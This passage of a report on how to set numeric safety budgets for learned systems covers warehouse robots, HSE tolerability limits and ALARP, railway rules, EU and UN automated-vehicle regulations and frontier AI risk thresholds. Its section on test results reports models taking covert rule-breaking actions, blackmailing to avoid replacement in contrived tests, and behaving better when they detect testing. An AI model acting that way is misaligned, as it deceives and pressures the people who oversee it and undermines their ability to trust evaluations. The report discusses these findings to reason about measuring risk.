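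TR 5469 covers other industries too, but it offers guidance rather than requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period for the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, developers will use the requirements alongside existing functional safety standards. A manufacturer who follows the drafts will therefore still need IEC 61508 or its equivalent.

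UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The manufacturer also tracks indicators in service to check that the argument still holds. The standard doesn't set an acceptable crash rate. A cost budget could be one claim in the safety case, supported by the tolerable injury rate and the estimate of q as evidence.

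### Keeping the learned policy outside the safety function

TR 5469 classifies a learned component partly by its role. The warehouse examples here are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | A network decides when to make an emergency stop |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but can't make its decisions | A network checks the stop's sensors for faults |
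| B1 and B2 | Helps only with development | A network helps engineers write or test the stop's software |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A driving policy affects how often the stop has to act |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function | A network on a separate computer predicts battery life |

It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can use existing safety standards for Class I. For Class II, they can add further methods to make up for the gaps. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep neural networks are likely to be in Class II or III. At level D, developers can use AI of any class, because existing standards already cover the equipment that keeps people safe.

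This gives designers a reason to claim level D, but the claim can be doubtful. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed a learned system for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. It estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before an emergency shutdown is needed. The shutdown uses conventional logic and triggers when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, regardless of the forecast.

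Flehmig and colleagues place the forecasting system at level D. But its purpose is to make emergency shutdowns less frequent, and TR 5469's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The forecast and the shutdown also use the same input data, so a sensor that reads too low could both mislead the operators and delay the shutdown. This kind of dependence makes the formula underestimate the hazard rate.

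The warehouse operator could use the same architecture by adding a laser scanner and a conventional emergency stop that doesn't depend on the learned policy. Suppose the robot has no soft bumper, so its budget is 0.008 collisions per shift, and the stop prevents 95% of collisions when it works. The policy can then head for a collision up to 0.008 / 0.05 = 0.16 times per shift. If the stop meets SIL 1 and the operator repairs it after the first failure, its breakdowns add fewer than 0.0001 collisions per shift. The medium policy, which would exceed the budget without the stop, now meets it. Running the fast policy on 15% of shifts and the medium policy on the rest also meets the budget and averages about 53 deliveries per shift, before subtracting deliveries lost to emergency stops.

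The 95% figure must apply to the collisions this policy would cause. If the policy mostly fails to detect objects close to the floor, and the scanner's beam passes above them, the stop will miss many of the same objects. If the stop prevented only 80% of collisions, the limit for the policy would fall from 0.16 to 0.04, and the medium policy would no longer qualify.

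## Using tolerability limits and the ALARP duty to set a budget

The conversion from injuries to collisions starts from a tolerable injury rate, which the warehouse operator has so far assumed. British regulation includes published limits on the risk of death and a legal duty to keep reducing risk even when it is below those limits. The workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained how the limits and the duty work together in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended to all industries a scheme it had first published for nuclear power stations in 1988.

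### Three regions of risk

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It normally rules out an activity in the unacceptable region, whatever its benefits. People accept a risk in the tolerable region because they want what the activity provides, but the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Risks in the broadly acceptable region are similar to those people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE doesn't usually press for further reductions unless a reasonably practicable measure is available.

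| Boundary | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for a worker | More than 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Unacceptable for a member of the public | More than 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable for either | Less than 1 in a million a year |
| Intolerable for society: one accident kills 50 or more people | More than 1 in 5,000 a year |

The first three rows give limits on individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies. The last row gives a limit on societal risk, which depends on how many people an accident could kill. HSE took this limit from a study of the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The limit applies directly only to major industrial installations, and HSE describes all these figures as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks.

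The scheme combines three ways of deciding how safe is safe enough. An equity-based criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually expressed as a maximum risk for any individual. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls whatever the circumstances. HSE points out that this could require a furniture factory to be as clean as a medicines factory.

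HSE objects to using the utility-based criterion alone because it sets no upper bound on risk. If an activity is profitable enough, a comparison of costs and benefits can justify any level of danger to the people nearby. A penalty weight has the same defect, as the warehouse's new shelving showed.

### The limits applied to the robot

To use the individual limits, the operator needs to know how often a collision kills someone and how many people share the risk. Suppose one collision in 100,000 is fatal, the robot works 730 shifts a year, and 20 workers share the risk equally. Each worker's annual risk of death from the robot is then

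collisions per shift × 730 × 10⁻⁵ / 20.

| Policy | Collisions per shift | Annual risk of death per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.02 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 1 in 27,000 |
| Fast | 0.50 | 1 in 5,500 |

All three policies fall in the tolerable region. The limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow about 2.7 collisions per shift, so an operator who used it as the budget would get the fast policy, with a multiplier of zero. HSE gives construction workers' risk of death in 1999/2000 as 1 in 21,438. Under that policy, the robot alone would expose each worker to about four times that risk.

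HSE acknowledges that these limits "rarely bite". It derived them for the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. Most of the pressure to make the robot safer therefore has to come from the ALARP duty.

### Gross disproportion

The leading case on what is reasonably practicable is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. As HSE quotes the judgment, the owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice", in money, time or trouble, of a safety measure. The owner may refuse the measure only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents is still compulsory, and an owner can't avoid the duty by claiming to be unable to afford it.

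HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases: it is grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. For harder cases, HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor, the ratio of cost to benefit at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Its nuclear specialists start from a rule of thumb that costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

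To compare the cost of a safety measure with the risk it removes, an analyst needs a value of preventing a fatality, which is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. If each of 100,000 people would pay £10 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value is £1 million. HSE used roughly that figure in 2001 and doubled it for deaths from cancer.

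HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through a chemical plant explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year over a plant life of 25 years. At 2003 values, the deaths contribute

20 × £1,336,800 × 10⁻⁵ × 25 = £6,684,

and the injuries bring the total to £9,283. With a disproportion factor of 10, it might be reasonable to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. This is a small sum for an accident that could kill 20 people, because the accident is so unlikely. HSE does not let the calculation settle the matter: a cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable risk, and an operator can't use one to avoid established good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective.

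We can do the same for the robot. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society at £2,264,000 for a workplace death and £45,600 for an injury that keeps someone off work for at least seven days. If one collision in 1,000 causes an injury of that kind, the average harm per collision is

£2,264,000 / 100,000 + £45,600 / 1,000 = about £68.

Suppose each delivery earns the operator £1.

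| Change of policy | Earnings lost per shift | Harm prevented per shift | Cost / benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast to medium | £8 | £27.30 | 0.3 |
| Medium to slow | £12 | £5.46 | 2.2 |

The first change is worth making with or without a disproportion factor. The second would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but with a disproportion factor of 3 the operator has to make it and run the slow policy on every shift.

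This result depends on the injury rate, which the operator knows only roughly. As the rate rises from 0.2 to 2.9 serious injuries per 1,000 collisions, the range estimated earlier, the ratio for the second change falls from 4.7 to about 1. An operator who wanted to keep the medium policy could choose the lowest injury rate and claim gross disproportion. The claim would probably fail, because HSE's checklist includes a sensitivity analysis and cautious inputs.

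### A cap and a price together

In optimisation terms, the tolerability limit is a constraint, and the ALARP duty resembles a price on every collision that remains. Let h be the average harm per collision in pounds, k the disproportion factor and b the value of a delivery. The operator then looks for the

highest J_r − w·J_c, subject to J_c ≤ d, where w = k·h / b.

For the robot, w is 3 × 68 / 1, or about 205 deliveries per collision, and d is at most 2.7. The technology-based criterion restricts which policies the operator may consider. If an emergency stop is good practice, for example, the operator considers only robots that have one.

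The only change a Lagrangian method needs to solve this problem is a minimum multiplier of w instead of zero. Training therefore continues to trade deliveries for safety after the policy meets the cap, and the multiplier rises above w only if the policy exceeds the cap.

A plain CMDP does not include this continuing duty. With a budget of 0.06, its optimal solution uses the medium policy on half the shifts, because the objective does not reward reducing collisions below the budget. If the operator adds the price of 205 to the objective, the slow policy becomes optimal and the average number of collisions falls to 0.02.

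The two approaches also divide the benefits of better technology differently. Under a plain budget, the operator could use the whole benefit of the soft bumper to make more deliveries. Under the combined objective, a bumper that makes deaths and serious injuries ten times less likely per collision lowers w to about 20.5. The medium policy then scores slightly higher than the others. Deliveries rise from 40 to 52, and serious injuries fall from 2 to 1 per 100,000 shifts. HSE lets operators relax a precaution when circumstances change, provided the risk is still ALARP.

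Like a penalty weight, the price makes the collision rate depend on business conditions. If the new shelving raises deliveries by half under every policy, going from medium to slow costs £18 per shift instead of £12. The ratio becomes 3.3, so the calculation selects the medium policy, and collisions rise from 0.02 to 0.10 per shift. The operator would therefore have to publish the resulting collision rate and update it when the business changes.

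A constant price is also a simplification, because HSE thinks the disproportion factor should rise with the risk. Suppose the factor is 2 up to 0.06 collisions per shift and 3 above that. The price is then about 136 deliveries per collision below 0.06 and 205 above it. Running the medium policy more often earns 150 deliveries per extra collision, so it is worthwhile only up to 0.06. The best choice is the even mixture of slow and medium, as under the original budget. A price that rises steeply enough at one point therefore has the same effect as a cap there, though someone still has to justify the steps in the factor.

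### Mixing up the limits

Even specialists misapply HSE's figures. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) describe errors they met as consultants to hazardous industries. They don't measure how common the errors are, but some are easy to reproduce with the robot.

One is to compare a group's risk with an individual's limit. Under the fast policy, the robot kills 0.00365 people a year on average. That is more than 1 in 1,000, so a careless analyst might declare the policy unacceptable, but each of the 20 workers has a risk of only 1 in 5,500. Stanley and colleagues give the conversion as

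individual risk = deaths per accident × accidents per year / number of people who share the risk.

In their example, an accident kills six of 30 operators and four of eight maintenance technicians. Each technician faces a higher risk than each operator, even though more operators die. A technician's chance of dying is 4/8 of the accident's frequency, and an operator's is 6/30.

By the same formula, a company could meet an individual limit without preventing any deaths. If the warehouse rotated 200 workers through the robot's area instead of 20, each worker's risk would fall by 90%, but the expected number of deaths would stay the same. Rotation would not help the company meet a limit on total harm, which is one reason to set both limits.

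For larger accidents, HSE guidance from 2012 extended the single 50-death point into a line on which the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. Stanley and colleagues describe the line as passing through 1 in 1,000 a year for ten deaths. It counts deaths in a single accident. A faulty software update that killed one worker in each of 50 warehouses would cause 50 separate accidents despite their common cause, so an operator of identical learned systems would need an additional limit on total deaths.

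Stanley and colleagues also warn against letting one scenario use up the limit for a whole site. The limit of 1 in 1,000 covers everything at work that could kill a person, including forklifts, falling pallets and ladders. A common rule of thumb is to allow each scenario a tenth of the limit, assuming that a site has about ten similar dangers. This lowers the robot's cap from 2.7 to 0.27 collisions per shift, which rules out running the fast policy on every shift.

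### Two railway rules

Railways in continental Europe have used two other rules, which the railway standard EN 50126 describes alongside ALARP. The French rule, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"), requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. The new system can be less safe in one respect if it makes up for this in another.

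The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, children between about 5 and 15. It takes their rate as 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year and allows a new technical system to add no more than a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year. The starting figure is now high for a rich country. HSE's tables give British death rates in 1999 of 1 in 6,907 for boys aged 5 to 14 and 1 in 8,696 for girls. A twentieth of those rates is about 7 in a million for boys and 6 in a million for girls.

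To apply GAMAB to the warehouse, suppose the robot replaces a human-driven truck that averaged 0.05 equally harmful collisions per shift. The table lists the resulting budget alongside the others.

| Source of the budget | Collisions allowed per shift | Best use of the three policies | Deliveries per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker limit of 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 | Fast on every shift | 60 |
| A tenth of the worker limit | 0.27 | Fast on 43% of shifts, otherwise medium | 55.5 |
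| GAMAB | 0.05 | Medium on 37.5% of shifts, otherwise slow | 44.5 |
| MEM | 0.027 | Medium on 9% of shifts, otherwise slow | 41.1 |
| Broadly acceptable limit of 1 in a million | 0.0027 | None qualifies | None |

The strictest budget is a thousandth of the loosest, although every row uses the same robot and the same workers. The ALARP calculation led to the slow policy and 0.02 collisions per shift, which in this example is stricter than every row except the last.

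GAMAB is probably the easiest rule to explain to workers, but the result depends on the unit of comparison. If the old truck made only 30 deliveries per shift, a comparison per delivery would allow the robot about 0.082 collisions per shift, because it makes more deliveries. GAMAB also carries over any danger that people had come to accept in the old system. MEM avoids this because it doesn't refer to an existing system, but it ignores the new system's benefits. Both rules set plain budgets, and an operator who has met them has no duty to improve further.

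### ALARP for software that can be retrained

In most cases, operators and inspectors compare the precautions in place with recognised good practice, without calculating anything. They assume that the people who agreed on that practice had already balanced cost against risk. Where a new technology has no relevant good practice, HSE expects the operator to follow existing practice as far as it goes and work out the rest from first principles. This applies to a learned driving policy, because its standards are still in draft, but the emergency stop beside it has well-established standards.

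Learned systems also change the cost side of the comparison. HSE accepts that an old plant may remain more dangerous than a new one, because adding equipment to an existing plant can be expensive and risky. That argument is weaker for a robot that can download a better policy overnight. The main cost is developing the policy, and the operator can spread that cost over the whole fleet.

Suppose a £500,000 training programme would cut collisions by 0.01 per shift with no loss of deliveries. For an operator with one robot, it would prevent about £2,500 of harm over five years. The cost would be 200 times the benefit, so the operator could refuse to fund the training. For an operator with 200 robots, it would prevent about £498,000 of harm over the same period, and the cost would be about equal to the benefit. The larger operator would have to pay for the training, even though each of its robots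 is no more dangerous than the smaller operator's.

The duty might then never end, since a developer can always train for longer. HSE says ALARP does not require continual improvement. Operators should review new methods from time to time, but have to adopt one only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate. Still, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), written for the UK government by a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, concluded that ALARP sometimes leads to ever stricter demands in the nuclear industry. It blamed demands that brought negligible benefits on unclear guidance and a culture of risk aversion among regulators and companies.

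The government's reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), cites a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. In March 2026 the government announced that it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. It also said an expert panel would clarify how the industry should apply HSE's three regions, but it did not propose to change them.

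Some lawyers doubt that the law should require gross disproportion. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes a judgment in *Quantum v Baker* that calls the test an "unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute. The Fingleton taskforce recommended replacing the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk.

For the robot, such a change could matter more than any of the published limits. If "proportionate" meant that costs should not exceed benefits, the disproportion factor would fall from 3 to 1, and a collision would count as much as 68 deliveries instead of 205. The operator could then run the medium policy on every shift, which would cause five times as many collisions as the slow one. The numerical limits would not prevent this, and the taskforce's review notes that the framework containing them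 is only regulators' policy, whereas the ALARP duty is law.

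## Numerical limits in the rules for automated driving and general-purpose AI

HSE publishes limits on the risk of death that apply across British industry. The rules for automated vehicles and general-purpose AI rarely contain such limits. The EU gives a death rate for automated vehicles, but only in a footnote, and manufacturers may use a different criterion. The UN and British rules compare the vehicle with a good human driver, while AI developers mostly base their thresholds on what a model can do.

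### One death per ten million hours

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type-approval, the official check that a vehicle model must pass before it goes on sale. It covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between hubs, or park themselves. A footnote suggests that 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered" as a criterion for introducing these vehicles. The figure is based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU.

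The figure covers road users outside the vehicle as well as passengers. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would be involved in about 0.55 deaths a year, or about one every 22 months. A million such vehicles would be involved in 365 deaths a year.

The conversion used for the warehouse robot turns this rate into a budget per trip. If one collision in 1,000 kills someone, the budget is 10⁻⁴ collisions per hour, or one per 20,000 half-hour trips.

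An hourly limit on deaths allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre. A shuttle averaging 20 km/h would be allowed five deaths per billion kilometres, while a truck averaging 80 km/h would be allowed 1.25. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, accepts fatalities per kilometre or per trip as alternatives. It also accepts a count of fatal accidents, under which a coach crash that killed 20 people would count once instead of 20 times.

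### Who sets the European number

The figure in the footnote is not binding, although the regulation is. The manufacturer must define its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data where available, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of technology. The manufacturer can choose another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations.

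Ciuffo and colleagues call the footnote "merely one example" and say that a criterion can even be qualitative. They suggest comparing a robotaxi with a taxi and an automated truck with an ordinary one. If no data exist on a truly comparable service, the manufacturer can propose a criterion based on expert judgement. They also point out that 10⁻⁷ reflects accident data but not the other two considerations, because the average includes drunk and reckless drivers and many of the vehicles lacked the latest safety technology.

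The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected to this arrangement when the regulation was in draft. It argued that authorities should set acceptable safety levels, because a manufacturer that defines the criteria decides how safe its own vehicles have to be. An authority could set a separate number for each use. This would answer the best argument for flexibility, which is that a single number would suit neither a parking system nor a motorway truck, without leaving the choice to the manufacturer.

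*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 and left the footnote unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, with a top speed of 30 km/h, as a step towards approving these systems in unlimited numbers. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year in the EU. A parking system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. This stricter rule is more realistic for parking than for road driving because a slow car can usually stop in time, and the manufacturer can lower the car's speed further where visibility is poor.

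### Collisions the vehicle must avoid

The EU regulation also contains binding numbers for particular situations. For example, another vehicle may cut in front of the automated one. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the closing speed, β is the maximum braking rate, ρ is the delay before braking starts and τ is the time to reach full braking. The regulation assumes gentler braking for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, because hard braking could throw them to the floor.

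| Closing speed | Time to collision, belted passengers | Time to collision, standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

If a car cuts in with two seconds left before impact, at a closing speed of 60 km/h, an automated taxi with belted passengers has to avoid a collision. A shuttle with standing passengers only has to reduce the danger. The requirement applies only if the car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

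An inspector can test this on a track without knowing how often such situations arise. But the rule doesn't limit the number of crashes. A vehicle could pass every test and still crash frequently if other cars often cut in closer than the table allows, so the regulation requires a separate assessment of the remaining risk.

### What the manufacturer has to prove

The manufacturer must show that the automated system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. If a robotaxi prevents ten deaths on straight roads but causes two extra deaths when turning across cyclists, it passes the overall comparison but fails the one for turning. Checking each scenario therefore protects cyclists better than a single average does. However, this protection depends on how the manufacturer divides driving into scenarios, because a broad category such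 as "turning at junctions" could hide the extra deaths.

The 2024 guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues describes several ways to estimate the remaining risk. A manufacturer can simulate many versions of each scenario and weight the results by how often the scenario occurs. It can also rerun recorded trips with the current software to see how many collisions that software would have had.

Another method breaks a rare failure into more common ones. Suppose a vehicle hits a pedestrian only if two detection systems both miss her, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, only one pedestrian in a million is missed by both. The manufacturer needs far less testing to measure each system's miss rate than to measure the combined rate. But if both systems fail in fog, the combined rate could be much higher, as with the shutdown valves that share a cause of failure.

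Some newer driving systems use a single AI model for everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. According to the regulatory index GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns about these end-to-end systems at a UN working group in October 2026 because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to find the cause of an accident. Multiplying failure rates is probably also less useful for these systems, since a single network has no obvious separate parts to test.

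*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a second addendum to the guidance, describes how the approval authority samples the manufacturer's evidence and runs or requests its own tests. The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its processes for finding and fixing safety problems. The certificate for that system lasts at most three years.

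After approval, the manufacturer must notify authorities of serious crashes without delay and report on the fleet every year. Under the 2024 guidance, the yearly report should include total distance and operating time, which would let an authority calculate deaths per hour. For a small fleet, that rate would be weak evidence of safety. At the suggested limit, the 1,500 vehicles in the earlier example would have no deaths in about 58% of years.

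### A careful and competent driver

The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted two regulations for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries, including the United States, that write such rules into their own law.

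According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must pose no unreasonable risk and at least match a competent human driver. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the January draft requires a safety case instead of setting a "single, bright-line performance metric". As with UL 4600, the manufacturer can use a crash rate as part of its argument.

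Countries are still working out how to apply the rules. A workshop on implementation first met on 15 October 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs also lists a British paper that identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no specific provision for assessing them. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering body SAE, proposes that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. This is sensible, but without an agreed limit, two authorities could accept the same analysis and still disagree about whether the risk was unreasonable.

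The European Commission has also presented possible indicators to the working group. It tested whether measures of near misses could separate crashes from normal driving in a data set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time to collision would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time, and distance to the vehicle ahead would about 88% of the time. These indicators could provide early warnings, but a regulator would still have to decide how many warnings to allow a fleet.

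Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads should be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. The Act sets no crash rate for either aim. A company seeking authorisation takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives, but the Act leaves most details of the required evidence to later rules.

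"Careful and competent" resembles the standard that British courts use to decide whether someone drove carelessly. A court considers what a good driver would have done in the circumstances, and doesn't need to know how often good drivers crash. An engineer who wants a budget does need to know. Suppose human driving causes 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and drunk or reckless drivers account for 10% of the hours and 40% of the deaths. The rate for everyone else is then

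0.6 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.9 = 0.67 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour,

so a vehicle that only matched the average driver would have a death rate 50% higher than the careful one. In practice, accident records rarely show who was normally careful. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that drivers in fatal accidents are not representative of careful and competent drivers, whether or not they caused the accident.

### A positive risk balance

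In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said that authorities should license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. The limit is therefore the harm from human driving, which falls as human drivers or their cars get safer. This resembles the French railway rule, GAMAB, but GAMAB also accepts a new system that is only as safe as the old one.

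A positive balance can still leave some people worse off. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians over ten years, and automated vehicles would kill 25 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 75, but pedestrian deaths would rise from 40 to 50. To prevent this, the ethics commission's rule would need a second limit, such as the EU's comparison for each scenario.

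The balance also depends on which trips the automated vehicles replace. If they mainly replace buses, which have low death rates per passenger, a comparison with the average car would overstate the safety benefit. The European guidance deals with this by comparing automated shuttles with buses.

### Acceptable risk in the EU's rules for AI

The EU's AI Act (2024) largely leaves vehicles to their own legislation. For other high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, it requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but sets no maximum for either. Providers must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and suit the system's purpose. For example, the maker of a system that screens X-rays could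 set a maximum share of missed tumours and test against it, but the Act doesn't specify whether one in 100 or one in 1,000 is acceptable.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that bring extra duties if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. This threshold identifies the models that need closer attention but doesn't limit the harm they may cause.

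The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it must define criteria for accepting each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks. They normally use tiers based on a model's capabilities, and include a safety margin for errors in their assessment. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, either as ranges of percentages and damage in euros, for example, or with a label such as "moderate". The code doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability.

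### Thresholds based on capabilities

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds. In its April 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI counted a model as having "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. The company committed to having safeguards in place before releasing such a model. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used "critical capability levels" similarly.

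These documents contain some numbers for severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Neither sets a maximum probability for such harm, whereas HSE sets one for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

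### Should frontier AI have risk thresholds?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider this directly in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. By a risk threshold they mean a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A company might, for instance, limit how far a model could raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage:

P(harm if the model is released) − P(harm if it is not) ≤ Y.

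This limits the harm that the model adds, whereas the warehouse budget limits the total number of collisions.

Their main argument for risk thresholds is that these are more principled. People care about a dangerous capability because of the harm that could follow, and how dangerous it is depends on who has access and what safeguards the company uses. Their main argument against risk thresholds is that companies can't yet estimate the risk reliably.

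An invented case illustrates both arguments. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 1% a year. A model that doubled everyone's chance would add about one percentage point. If safeguards stopped 95% of the attackers from getting this help, the model would add about 0.05 points, and the company could release it under a limit of 0.1 points. But if there were 10,000 attackers, the model would add about half a point with the same safeguards and exceed the limit. A controlled trial can measure how much a model helps novices, but it can't measure how many attackers there are.

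Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model. They also think regulators should explore setting risk thresholds, because regulators are the more legitimate decision-makers. In the example, the company would use the 0.1-point limit to decide how much help to attackers was too much, then test whether the model gave that much. If it published both numbers and the estimated number of attackers, outsiders could challenge the estimate.

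*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) builds on this approach. It proposes that a developer first state how much risk it will tolerate, then pair measurable signs of danger with the safeguards needed to stay within that tolerance. For instance, a higher score on a test of hacking skill would require safeguards that block a larger share of attacks. This makes the reasoning easier to check, though the links between test scores, safeguards and harm still depend heavily on expert judgement.

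### From test results to a budget

Developers and outside testers already publish figures closer to the warehouse's collision rate. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Anti-scheming training reduced the rate from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

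No developer appears to have published a maximum for such a rate. One would be easy to write, such as "covert actions in at most 0.1% of test runs", but whether a model met it would depend on which situations the testers chose, because the tests deliberately create situations in which a model might misbehave. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of whether models would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, the highest rates were 96%, but the scenario was contrived and the figure doesn't measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use.

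To connect a test rate to harm, a developer would need an estimate like

serious incidents per year = runs per year × share of runs with an opportunity × rate of unsanctioned actions × chance that an action causes serious harm.

Suppose customers start ten million runs a year, one run in 1,000 gives the model an opportunity like those in the test, and one unsanctioned action in 100 causes serious harm. If the model took an unsanctioned action in 0.4% of those opportunities, the service would have 0.4 serious incidents a year. A developer that accepted at most one serious incident every ten years would need a rate of 0.1% or lower.

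Logs of real use could supply the number of runs and help estimate how often opportunities arise. The chance of serious harm is harder to estimate, especially if the worst incidents have never happened. The rate measured in tests may also be lower than the rate in real use, because models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better. The Apollo and OpenAI researchers found signs of this and warned that it could explain part of the improvement they measured.

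The developer would also have to define a run. If agents move from ten-minute to ten-hour tasks, a limit of 0.1% per run allows one-sixtieth as many unsanctioned actions per hour of work. As with the warehouse fleet, the limit also has to tighten as use grows. If use grew from ten million to 100 million runs a year, the developer would have to reduce the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% to stay at one serious incident every ten years.

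## Why public bodies prefer caps on risk to prices on harm

British, European and UN rules mostly set maximum risks or compare machines with human drivers. A regulator could instead charge companies for each death or injury and let them decide how much safety to buy, as many economists recommend for pollution. Regulators rarely charge for deaths this way, partly because many people find it offensive to exchange lives for money.

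### Exchanges that people refuse to consider

A taboo trade-off is an explicit comparison or exchange that violates people's sense of what certain relationships require. The term comes from *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997), which traces the offence to a clash between four ways of organising social life. People share some things as a community, obey authority in some matters, insist on equal turns or equal votes in others, and buy and sell the rest. Offering money for a vote, unlike haggling over a car, causes outrage because it applies market rules to something that people think should be equal.

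On this account, which Fiske and Tetlock summarise as "to compare is to destroy", people can refuse to put a price on a life even when they could calculate one. Someone who works out how much money he would accept for his child has already shown other people that he isn't a proper parent, whatever figure he reaches.

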